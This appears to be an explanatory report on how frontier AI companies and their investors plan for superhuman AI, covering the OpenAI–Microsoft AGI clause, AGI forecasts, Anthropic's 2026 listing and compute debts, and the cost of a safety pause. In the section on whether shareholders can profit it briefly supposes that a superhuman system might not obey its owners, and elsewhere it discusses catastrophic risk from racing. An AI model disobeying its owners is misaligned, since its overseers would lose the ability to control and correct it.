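# How companies and investors plan for superhuman AI

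## The companies, the investors and the machine they expect

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known of these frontier companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Their leaders expect to build, perhaps within a few years, machines that do nearly all intellectual work better than people do. Cloud providers, chipmakers, investment funds and stock-market investors are funding the attempt. The expectation has already led to unusual legal and financial documents, including a contract that was to lapse if a machine became capable enough and a share prospectus with a warning about the survival of humanity.

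### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Superhuman AI, which many people call superintelligence, outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world rather than its abilities. It changes living standards or the course of history at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, the economists Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025) borrow Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's picture of it as a "datacenter full of geniuses" working in every domain.

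Generality and impact don't always go together. An AGI that cost more to run than the people it replaced might change little for years, while a system that was brilliant only at biology could transform medicine.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. A model writes code and runs experiments for its successor, which then does the same work faster or better, so progress accelerates. This acceleration may not continue. Each round still needs compute (chips, data centres and electricity), and the effect fades if new improvements get harder to find faster than the models get better at finding them. But recursive self-improvement is the main reason to think that the gap between AGI and superhuman AI could be short. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that the process was starting across the industry and had made AI advance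 "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026.

### A contract that hung on a definition

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and for years their agreement said that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from start to finish. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition is hard to apply in a commercial dispute because it leaves unclear which work counts and who measures it. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more measurable definition, under which AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest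 investors, about $100 billion.

The two tests could produce opposite results. A system that outdid most professionals but earned no more than it cost to run would pass the Charter's test and fail the profit test. A popular assistant with a lot of advertising might pass the profit test but fail the Charter's.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft kept AGI as a term in their agreement but changed who would decide whether it had been reached. OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Once the panel agreed, OpenAI would no longer have to share revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its right to OpenAI's confidential research methods. That right would otherwise last until 2030, and it covered models meant only for internal use. If AI had begun to do AI research by the time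 the panel agreed, Microsoft would lose access to these methods and models when they were about the most valuable things OpenAI owned.

Six months later the companies replaced the definition with fixed dates. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, the revenue share runs through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap, and Microsoft's licence to models and products runs through 2032. Willison interpreted that phrase as the end of the clause. According to GeekWire, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached."

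### Dates, and how far to trust them

Forecasts of AGI also depend on how the term is defined. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expects AGI within two to three years, meaning a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he has proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI, which almost no human would pass. The system would have to work out general relativity knowing only the physics of 1911. A system could meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter by outperforming people at most paid work and still fail Hassabis's test, so a predicted date for meeting one standard does not apply to the other.

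Hassabis now expects AGI sooner than he did in June 2026. He gave three to five years then, which points to 2029–2031. In October he gave two to three years, which points to late 2028 or 2029. A Chinese report that covers both forecasts, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), also gives his estimate that AGI will have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed.

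*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. That month, Todd writes, AI also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In April, models could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, and Todd thought they were on track to reach six hours by the end of the year. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, but Todd found no large effects so far on output or employment across the economy.

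There are still decent reasons to doubt company forecasts. People who raise money on a forecast have an incentive to predict an early date, and some of their dates have already passed. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a running scorecard on the website AI Forecast Ledger, lists only one of five settled predictions as having come true by September 2026. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. But five is a tiny sample, and the site collects the loudest claims. It also grades predictions only as hits or misses, so one that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never does.

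Todd scored many more forecasts over 18 months and found that nearly every group made the opposite error, underestimating how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events) underestimated it most, and AI researchers did so too. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics was about 2054. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months.

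If that rule held at longer range, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine. Applying it this way is a stretch, since Todd derived it from short-range claims, mostly about things that are easy to measure, like test scores and revenue. AGI also includes abilities that no test yet covers well, and leaders' forecasts about those deserve the most doubt. Still, someone planning around these companies can't treat their dates as mere salesmanship, because the recent record suggests that such dates are roughly right, though somewhat early.

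### Who decides, and with whose money

| Who | What they supply | What they can lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier companies | Researchers, models, and the choice of how fast to go | The prize (the commercial value of being first, or among the first, to build superhuman AI); the company itself, if its bills outrun its revenue |
| Cloud and chip companies | Compute, a route to customers, and much of the investment | The value of their shares; data centres built for a tenant that cannot pay |
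| Venture and sovereign funds | Money before a company lists on a stock exchange; sovereign funds invest a state's savings | Their stake |
| Public shareholders | Money on a larger scale, and a daily verdict in the share price | Their stake, often with little say in how the company is run |
| Lenders | Money for equipment and buildings, at agreed interest | The loan, with no share of the prize to make up for it |
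| Governments | Contracts, laws and permits | Control over a technology with military uses; the safety of their citizens |

The rows overlap, and Anthropic is the clearest case. When it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that both companies also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models for a fee, and sell competing models of their own. Sales through cloud marketplaces, including Microsoft's, brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". The chip designers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom also bought shares, in a private sale at the listing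 price.

OpenAI also raises money from companies that supply it. In early 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank put in $30 billion each. According to GeekWire's reading of the filings, OpenAI in turn expanded its cloud contract with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years. A supplier in this position gains from its customer's growth both as a shareholder and by renting out more computing capacity.

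Anthropic has also promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". Spread evenly, the two minimums come to about $27 billion a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the minimums would take about two-fifths of a year's revenue. Anthropic's customers, however, can cut their usage quickly. A company with commitments like these would still have to pay for the chips if it decided to train its next model more slowly.

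Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, highlights a warning that missing some obligations could trigger defaults on others, make debt due sooner and put access to computing at risk.

Public shareholders have arrived more recently, at least as direct owners of companies whose main business is AI. SpaceX, which trains its own models as well as launching rockets, listed in June 2026, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, expected OpenAI to follow in 2027. Owning shares does not necessarily bring much influence. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells stock to the public, ordinary shares carry one vote each, a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes.

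A government can be an AI company's customer, regulator and opponent at the same time. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow the military every lawful use of it, which included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, and that a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September.

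Most of the world's people are not in the table. They don't provide the money or make the decisions, but they can lose as much as the people who do.

### The danger that speed adds

AI development can be compared to a haulage firm that has to move a hill of gravel through a village and earns a bonus if it finishes before a rival. Stronger engines get the job done sooner. The equivalent in AI is capability work, which makes models able to do more. Better brakes make an accident less likely. The equivalent is safety work, which means testing models for dangerous behaviour, training them to stay within their instructions and monitoring what they do. The line between the two is blurry, because a driver with good brakes may drive faster.

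The hazard is the chance of a serious crash in a given month, provided there has been none so far. If the hazard is *h* a month and the job takes *t* months, the chance of at least one crash is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*. At 1% a month for 24 months, that is 21%. If the firm hurries and finishes in 12 months, and this doubles the hazard to 2%, the total risk stays at about 21%, since the lorries spend half as long on the road. If hurrying triples the hazard to 3%, the risk rises to 31%. Hurrying therefore adds risk only when the hazard grows by a larger factor than the time shrinks. With AI, unlike gravel, the danger continues past the end of the job, because a superhuman system built without enough safety work keeps running after its makers have won the race.

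An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker, as when the haulier collects the bonus while the villagers risk being run over. Courts and insurers ordinarily push part of that cost back onto the firm, which pays damages and higher premiums after a crash. Anthropic has told investors that this mechanism may not work for AI. Nolan quotes it as saying that after a catastrophic incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity to pay.

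A hypothetical example shows how this tilts a decision. Suppose that moving faster would add $100 billion to the value of a $1.5 trillion company, but would also add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that destroys the company. The shareholders' expected loss is 1% of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion, so moving faster leaves them $85 billion better off in expectation. The result is the same if the catastrophe also kills a million strangers, because the calculation counts only the shareholders' losses.

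Executives and shareholders face the same risks from AI as everyone else, so self-interest gives them some reason for caution. Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and presumably includes himself and his family in that. But self-interest leads each of them to weigh only a few lives out of eight billion. AI could also benefit people outside the companies. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and argues that not building AI either deprives people of such cures or leaves the technology to authoritarian governments. If he is right, delay also harms people, and a company's accounts omit that harm too. Whether a company goes too fast for everyone else's good depends on the size of both effects, and nobody has measured either one well.

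Competition makes the problem harder because a company that holds back reduces only its own contribution to the danger and may let a less careful competitor win. It also remains exposed to that competitor's mistakes. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors about the risk from a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI, even if Anthropic's own models cause no harm. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

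Anthropic's prospectus contains the same conflict in legal language. The company tells investors that its success depends on having the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, sees recursive self-improvement as the company's core business plan, which it says it must achieve or lose to its rivals. A company gains from getting there early but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. The central questions are whether this competition pushes capability work ahead of safety work, and what would have to change before a company could wait without losing to its rivals.

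## Deciding how much to invest in superhuman AI

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 showed how much public investors would pay for the expectation of superhuman AI. The company sold its shares at $83 each, above the range it had first suggested (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares closed their first day at just over $97, while worries about AI pushed the main US share indexes to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so at a valuation of $1.5 trillion buyers paid more than 300 times that year's sales. They were betting that the company would grow much larger, and the frontier companies make a similar bet when they order chips.

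### Valuing the prize

An investor can estimate the payoff from superhuman AI by multiplying several guesses. The table starts with Anthropic's reported estimate of its market, more than $30 trillion a year. The other inputs are illustrative.

| Step | Guess | Running result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly value of the work AI could do | $30tn | $30tn |
| Part of that value that AI sellers manage to charge for | 20% | $6tn |
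| One company's share of those sales | 25% | $1.5tn |
| Profit left after all costs and tax | 25% | $375bn a year |
| What a buyer would pay for that profit | 20 times | $7.5tn, ten years from now |
| Discount for waiting ten years, at 10% a year | divide by 2.59 | $2.9tn today |
| Chance that shareholders can still collect | 90% | $2.6tn |
| Chance that the company succeeds | 30% | $0.78tn |

This estimate is about half the price at which Anthropic listed. If AI sellers can charge 40% of the value of the work instead of 20%, the estimate doubles to $1.56 trillion, roughly the listing price. At 5%, it drops to $195 billion, so two investors who agree on every other assumption could still differ eightfold. The $195 billion figure is close to the research firm New Constructs' low-end valuation of Anthropic, $144 billion, which is cited in Stanciuc (2026), *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's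 IPO, sees $685B in revenue*.

Multiplying the guesses only works if each one assumes the others are true. The 90%, for instance, must be the chance that shareholders can collect in a world where machines do most intellectual work, which may be lower than in an ordinary decade. Expectations of very fast growth might also push up interest rates, and with them the discount rate. The table also leaves out the 70% of cases where the company fails to build superhuman AI but still has a decent software business.

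Professional investors mostly start from the next few years instead. The data firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that, to justify an earlier valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic would need $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030 and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) of 40–50%. If the margin fell below 35%, the company's fair value would drop by 70–81%. At the same ratio of revenue to valuation, a $1.5 trillion valuation would require roughly $540–700 billion of revenue in 2030. Goldman Sachs analysts forecast $685 billion, near the top of that range, though Goldman was one of the banks leading the sale. Anthropic reportedly expected $190–200 billion in 2028, so revenue would have to grow almost 90% a year for two years to reach Goldman's forecast.

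*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates what a buyer of Anthropic shares would earn over ten years at a company valuation of $2 trillion, if revenue after the first year grew as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade. With first-year revenue of $82 billion, the buyer would earn 2.2–4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% paid by a US government bond. With $193 billion, the buyer would earn 11.4–13.9% a year. The actual listing price was a quarter lower, which adds roughly three percentage points a year to each figure. At that price, a buyer in the lower-revenue case would earn about as much as the bondholder, or slightly more, while taking far more risk.

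### What the $30 trillion measures

Anthropic's $30 trillion estimate is of its total addressable market, the revenue it would take in a year if it won every sale in its market (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate*). Anthropic reportedly counted all the work that AI models could do, which makes the market roughly the size of the US economy, or a quarter of the world's. The venture investor Alex Brunicki told Nolan that the market for a product that replaces a worker's whole task is the labour market for that task. He expected professionals to treat the number as a kind of mission statement and build their own forecasts, while small investors might take it literally.

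For comparison, the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500 share index had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion last year, according to 鲍 in *Anthropic拟向投资者披露超30万亿美元市场潜力，IPO估值目标约2万亿美元*. SpaceX had earlier claimed a market of $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion from AI. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor known for his work on valuation, thought SpaceX's AI estimate had reached the limit of what was reasonable and was starting to exceed it.

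The bigger problem is that the figure is based on what customers pay people to do the work. Suppose a contract review costs $1,000 in lawyers' time and a model can do it for $20. A company with the only capable model might charge $900. Two companies with equally good models would undercut each other until the price came close to $20, and the customer would keep nearly all of the $980 saved. The market would then be about 98% smaller than the figure implies, even though AI did the same amount of work.

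Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that sells for $1 today would sell for about 28 cents in six months and 8 cents in a year. Customers would have to buy about 13 times as much of it each year as the year before to keep revenue from it level.

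Anthropic's revenue has still grown, rising 14-fold in a year to $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Customers bought far more AI, and presumably many moved to newer models that could do more valuable work. Epoch's estimate follows a fixed level of ability, so it doesn't show what the newest models earn, but it does suggest that a company has to renew its lead over rivals every few months. When Anthropic's models lost ground to OpenAI's in the third quarter, its growth slowed to about 45% over three months, which Mowshowitz called "not good growth" by the company's own standards. Brunicki also expected pressure from specialised models that companies build on cheap open-source systems.

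### One winner, or a cheap commodity

Some investors expect that whichever company builds superhuman AI first will take nearly the whole market. Their argument depends on recursive self-improvement. If one company is six months ahead of another when its models start to speed up its research tenfold, it will have made five years of ordinary progress by the time the follower reaches the same point. It could then sell work that nobody else can do and use the income to buy more compute. This assumes that the leader has enough chips to run the extra experiments, and that the follower learns little from the leader's products or from staff who change jobs.

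The opposite view is that AI will become a commodity, because companies buy chips from the same few suppliers, hire from the same pool of researchers, and have customers who can switch quickly. Airlines changed how people travel but made little money for their shareholders, and the same could happen with AI. If so, it makes sense to spend less on developing frontier models and buy another company's model a few months later.

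So far the market looks more like close competition than a runaway lead, with high prices for the newest models and rapidly falling prices for anything older. But if Amodei is right that AI began speeding up its own development only around the summer of 2026, most of this evidence comes from before that speedup had much time to take effect, so it can't rule out a single winner.

An investor can weigh both views by their probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company wins outright and is worth $10 trillion, and a 90% chance that it ends up as one of several competitors, worth $0.5 trillion. The average is $1.45 trillion, close to Anthropic's listing price. About 70% of that value comes from the chance of winning outright, and if the company doesn't win, the buyer loses about two-thirds of the money. A board that slows down and loses the chance of winning outright therefore gives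 up most of the value its shareholders paid for.

Shareholders might not profit even if their company wins the race to build superhuman AI. On a web page about its structure, OpenAI advised people to view any investment in it "in the spirit of a donation", because it may be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". It also capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, though it dropped the cap in its 2025 reorganisation. Under earlier terms, Microsoft's rights would also have lapsed at AGI, just when they became most valuable.

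A government could tax away the profits of superhuman AI or take control of the company, and the system might not obey its owners. AI might also make most goods so cheap that an extra million dollars would hardly improve the owner's life. Chatterji and colleagues still list how firms will be structured and how they will invest under transformative AI among the open research questions, so a 90% chance of collecting on the investment is a guess with little evidence behind it.

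### What the company's calculation leaves out

Counting other people's gains and losses (the externality) can reverse a company's investment decision. For example, a hypothetical company worth $1 trillion is considering a faster programme.

| Outcome | Chance | Change for the company | Change for everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 20% | +$5tn | +$10tn |
| Catastrophe | 5% | −$1tn | −$100tn |
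| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected change | | +$0.95tn | −$3tn |

The company's expected gain is 20% of $5 trillion minus 5% of $1 trillion, or $0.95 trillion. Other people can expect $2 trillion of benefits and $5 trillion of losses, a net loss of $3 trillion. The combined total is −$2.05 trillion. The company should therefore go ahead if it counts only its own gains and losses, but not if it counts everyone's.

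The total would turn positive only if the chance of catastrophe fell below about 3%. The company's own expected gain changes little with that chance, because the company can lose at most the $1 trillion it is worth. With a 20% chance of success, the chance of catastrophe can be at most 80%, and even then the company would come out $0.2 trillion ahead on average.

The result depends on the benefits as much as the losses. If success brought other people a little over $20 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the programme would break even for the world at the same 5% risk. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases might well use a larger number than that. Someone who thinks a catastrophe could mean extinction would object that $100 trillion, less than one year of world output, is far too low a figure for the loss. The example can't settle that disagreement, but it shows that a high share price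 is poor evidence for either view, because shareholders' returns reflect only a small part of what is at stake.

Anthropic's legal form is supposed to narrow this gap. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. The duty doesn't specify how much weight each should get. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) points out that Anthropic lists harms to the public as possible costs to itself, and proposes a second document that would count the harms to others. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's worry about AI is sincere but thinks it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because it didn't lead him to delay the listing.

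### The bill for compute

Most of the spending so far comes from the companies that own the data centres. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. By late October, these four companies and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The count includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

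The spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, which means they spend more on running costs, buildings and equipment than they bring in. They have to cover the difference by using savings, borrowing or selling shares.

If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% annual return, the $740 billion budgeted for 2026 must bring in roughly $195 billion of cash profit in each of those years. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, before costs. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because buildings outlast chips and the big companies also use AI in their own advertising and cloud businesses. But next year's spending will need its own return.

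Anthropic's finances are better than its reported losses suggest. Stan reports a loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it a one-off charge. Mowshowitz explains the $80 billion loss in the first half as an accounting effect of Anthropic's rising share price, which required the company to revalue notes that would convert into shares. Anthropic's cash flow in that half was positive, at $3.9 billion.

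Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic roughly $2 for every $1 of revenue in the first half of 2025, but 55 cents in the first half of 2026, according to Zinner (2026) in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. The trend reversed in the third quarter, when revenue grew 47%, to $16.96 billion, while the compute bill grew 77%, to $9.86 billion, or 58% of revenue, according to calculations by Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. If both growth rates continued, compute would take all of Anthropic's revenue within three more quarters. They probably won't, since the quarter included an unusual amount of short-term buying, but the ratio of compute costs to revenue is worth watching for investors who want early warning of trouble.

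Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus $14.8 billion of unused credit. The public share sale raised roughly $81 billion more, nearly all of it for the company. Its compute commitments are much larger. Mowshowitz put them at roughly $800 billion in October, and they totalled about $900 billion in the November filings. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres.

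### Leases, loans and suppliers who invest

No AI company could pay such sums in advance, so others build the data centres and rent them out. The owner of a data centre borrows to build it and wants a tenant who will sign a lease for many years, because the lender wants steady rent. The tenant secures scarce capacity with little money up front, but must then pay a fixed rent even if demand falls, when its costs could otherwise have fallen too.

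Chips can be financed in a similar way. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor newsletter from June 2026, describes a roughly $36 billion deal that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were reportedly arranging. A company set up for the purpose would borrow the money, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, whose rent would repay the lenders. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders would be left with used chips that might have lost much of their value. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, would cover part of that loss for the lenders with first claim on repayment. The deal was reportedly meant to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet, so anyone who looks only at what Anthropic has borrowed would miss it.

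Suppliers also invest directly. In March 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets revenue targets. Amazon bought $5 billion in April and offered up to $15 billion more, in steps tied to Anthropic's compute capacity milestones. Zinner explains that some older Amazon loans let the two companies cancel out what they owe each other. Anthropic can therefore use a cloud company's investment to pay that same company for chips.

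This can be reasonable. Google and Amazon are natural lenders because they can raise money more cheaply than Anthropic and know the equipment well. The danger is that a single setback could cause them several losses at once. If demand for Claude fell, Amazon could lose both rent from Anthropic and part of the value of its Anthropic shares. Lucent and other telecoms equipment makers lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s and suffered large losses when those customers failed. OpenAI depends in a similar way on Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft.

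### Too little or too much

Executives have defended the spending by arguing that building too little would be worse than building too much. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but being late to superintelligence would be worse.

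Under a standard rule from operations research, a company should build enough capacity to meet demand with probability *u*/(*u* + *o*), where *u* is the loss from each dollar of capacity it lacks and *o* is the loss from each dollar of capacity that stands idle. If missing capacity costs four times as much per dollar as idle capacity, the company should build enough to have an 80% chance of meeting demand. That chance falls to 10% if idle capacity costs nine times as much as missing capacity.

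Pichai and Zuckerberg run companies that can absorb the cost of many idle chips, but Amodei is in a different position. At a conference in December 2025, he said that too little capacity could send customers to competitors and too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that his answer was to plan around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so that Anthropic could still meet its obligations if demand fell short. He was describing how to check that the company would survive rather than how much capacity to aim for, but the reasoning is similar.

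Caution can also be expensive if it leaves a company short of compute, and Anthropic's results are decent evidence of this. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute, which turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

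The executives' argument is weaker for the industry as a whole. Part of *u* is the business that a company loses to rivals with more chips. When one company builds a data centre, it therefore raises the cost of a shortage for its rivals and gives them a reason to build too. They may all end up with the same market shares as before and much larger debts.

The bubble objection is therefore worth taking seriously. Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter, called the $30 trillion claim absurd and told readers to expect a collapse. New Constructs called Anthropic's listing the "most ridiculous IPO of 2026". *Investors Disturbed by Anthropic's Financial Data* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that even some existing backers doubted the earlier target of $2 trillion after seeing an investor presentation in October. The final price was a quarter below that target. Nolan sees a similarity to the dot-com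 boom, when companies also used an imagined future market to justify prices that their accounts couldn't.

Anthropic's revenue is real and has grown faster than almost anyone expected, which is an important difference but doesn't refute the objection. Investors can lose money on a technology that works if they pay too much, or if competition passes the gains to customers. Railways changed Britain, and many people who bought railway shares in the mania of the 1840s still lost money. The objection is strongest against debt. A shareholder who overpays on a forecast loses some savings, but a company that borrowed on the same forecast may have to keep selling and expanding just to meet its payments.

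### What a pause would cost

The cost of a pause depends partly on when Anthropic's fixed payments fall due. The company left the payment table blank in its October prospectus, but the version of 10 November lists $900.9 billion of commitments, mostly for compute. Of this, $451.6 billion falls due by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. If the payments after the first year are spread evenly, they come to about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030.

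Suppose Anthropic stops training stronger models but keeps selling its current ones. Its third-quarter results imply other costs of about $31 billion a year, which brings its first-year bills to roughly $101 billion. Revenue at the third-quarter pace is $68 billion a year. The table shows the gap Anthropic would have to fill if revenue held steady, and if it fell because customers moved to better models elsewhere.

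| Yearly revenue during the pause | Shortfall after one year | Shortfall after two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady at $68bn | $34bn | $114bn |
| A quarter lower, $51bn | $50bn | $147bn |
| Half as high, $34bn | $67bn | $181bn |

With the money from its listing, Anthropic has roughly $225 billion in cash, investments and unused credit. If its revenue halved, it could still pay for a one-year pause, but a two-year pause would use about 80% of this money and a third year would exhaust it. These figures are approximate and probably somewhat too pessimistic, since the costs are likely to include staff pay in shares, which uses no cash.

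So a company that has just raised this much could still afford its contracts during a short pause. A larger cost is the lost growth. On Cape Fear Advisors' two paths, next year's revenue would be $82 billion or $193 billion, so a year at $68 billion would forgo between $14 billion and $125 billion of sales. The share price would probably fall too, which would make it more expensive to raise money.

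A company can no longer afford to pause once the bills have used up its savings, or sooner if lenders lose patience. A company with little cash would reach that point within months. Google's offer of $20 billion depends on revenue targets, so Anthropic might lose access to the money just when it needed it. To estimate how long it can pause, a company can divide its available money by its expected monthly shortfall during the pause, which is its bills minus its revenue. If the result is shorter than the pause the safety work needs, the company has already given up its ability to stop for that long.

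A company's ability to cut spending later depends on the cancellation terms in its contracts. Anthropic owes fixed minimums to Google and Amazon and must pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion by 2033. Together, these commitments average about $34 billion a year, half of its annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic can cancel only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract or, in Microsoft's case, for capacity that never arrives. Its contracts with SpaceXAI rise to about $3.1 billion a month, but from early 2027 either side can cancel them on 90 days' notice. A company that wants to be able to slow down could ask for more terms like these, though suppliers would presumably charge extra for them.

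A pause in training would also free many chips. Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, by Kahn's figures, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) puts total compute and infrastructure costs at $8.945 billion. This suggests that nearly three-quarters of the compute went to other work, chiefly research. The split is uncertain, because Kahn's figure for research computing, $9.7 billion, is larger than that total. At the third-quarter rate of spending, three-quarters of the bill would be about $29 billion a year. If Anthropic sold half of that capacity to customers at cost, it would recover around $14 billion, more than a third of the first-year shortfall in the steady-revenue case.

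Selling the extra capacity works when customers are waiting for it, as the $5 billion of short-term purchases suggests they were in the summer of 2026. If demand is weak, the extra supply mostly drives prices down. Safety research is then a cheaper use of the chips, because the company has already paid for them and gives up few sales by running tests on them. But it needs enough researchers with experiments ready to run, and some of those experiments involve training new models, which a strict pause might forbid.

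The cost of pausing depends heavily on what rivals do. If Anthropic paused alone, it should expect something like the bottom row of the table, because customers would leave for better models. If its competitors paused too, customers would have no better models to switch to and revenue might stay near the top row, although several companies would be trying to sell their spare compute at once.

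## Reading what financial markets expect

An AI company's share price reflects investors' expectations about both the technology and that particular business. Interest rates are a broader gauge because everyone who saves or borrows has some effect on them. People who expect AI to make them several times richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher interest. If enough people expected either outcome, long-term interest rates should rise years before superhuman AI exists. In the best evidence so far, however, long-term rates have tended to fall around releases of new AI models.

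### Why fast growth and doom should both raise rates

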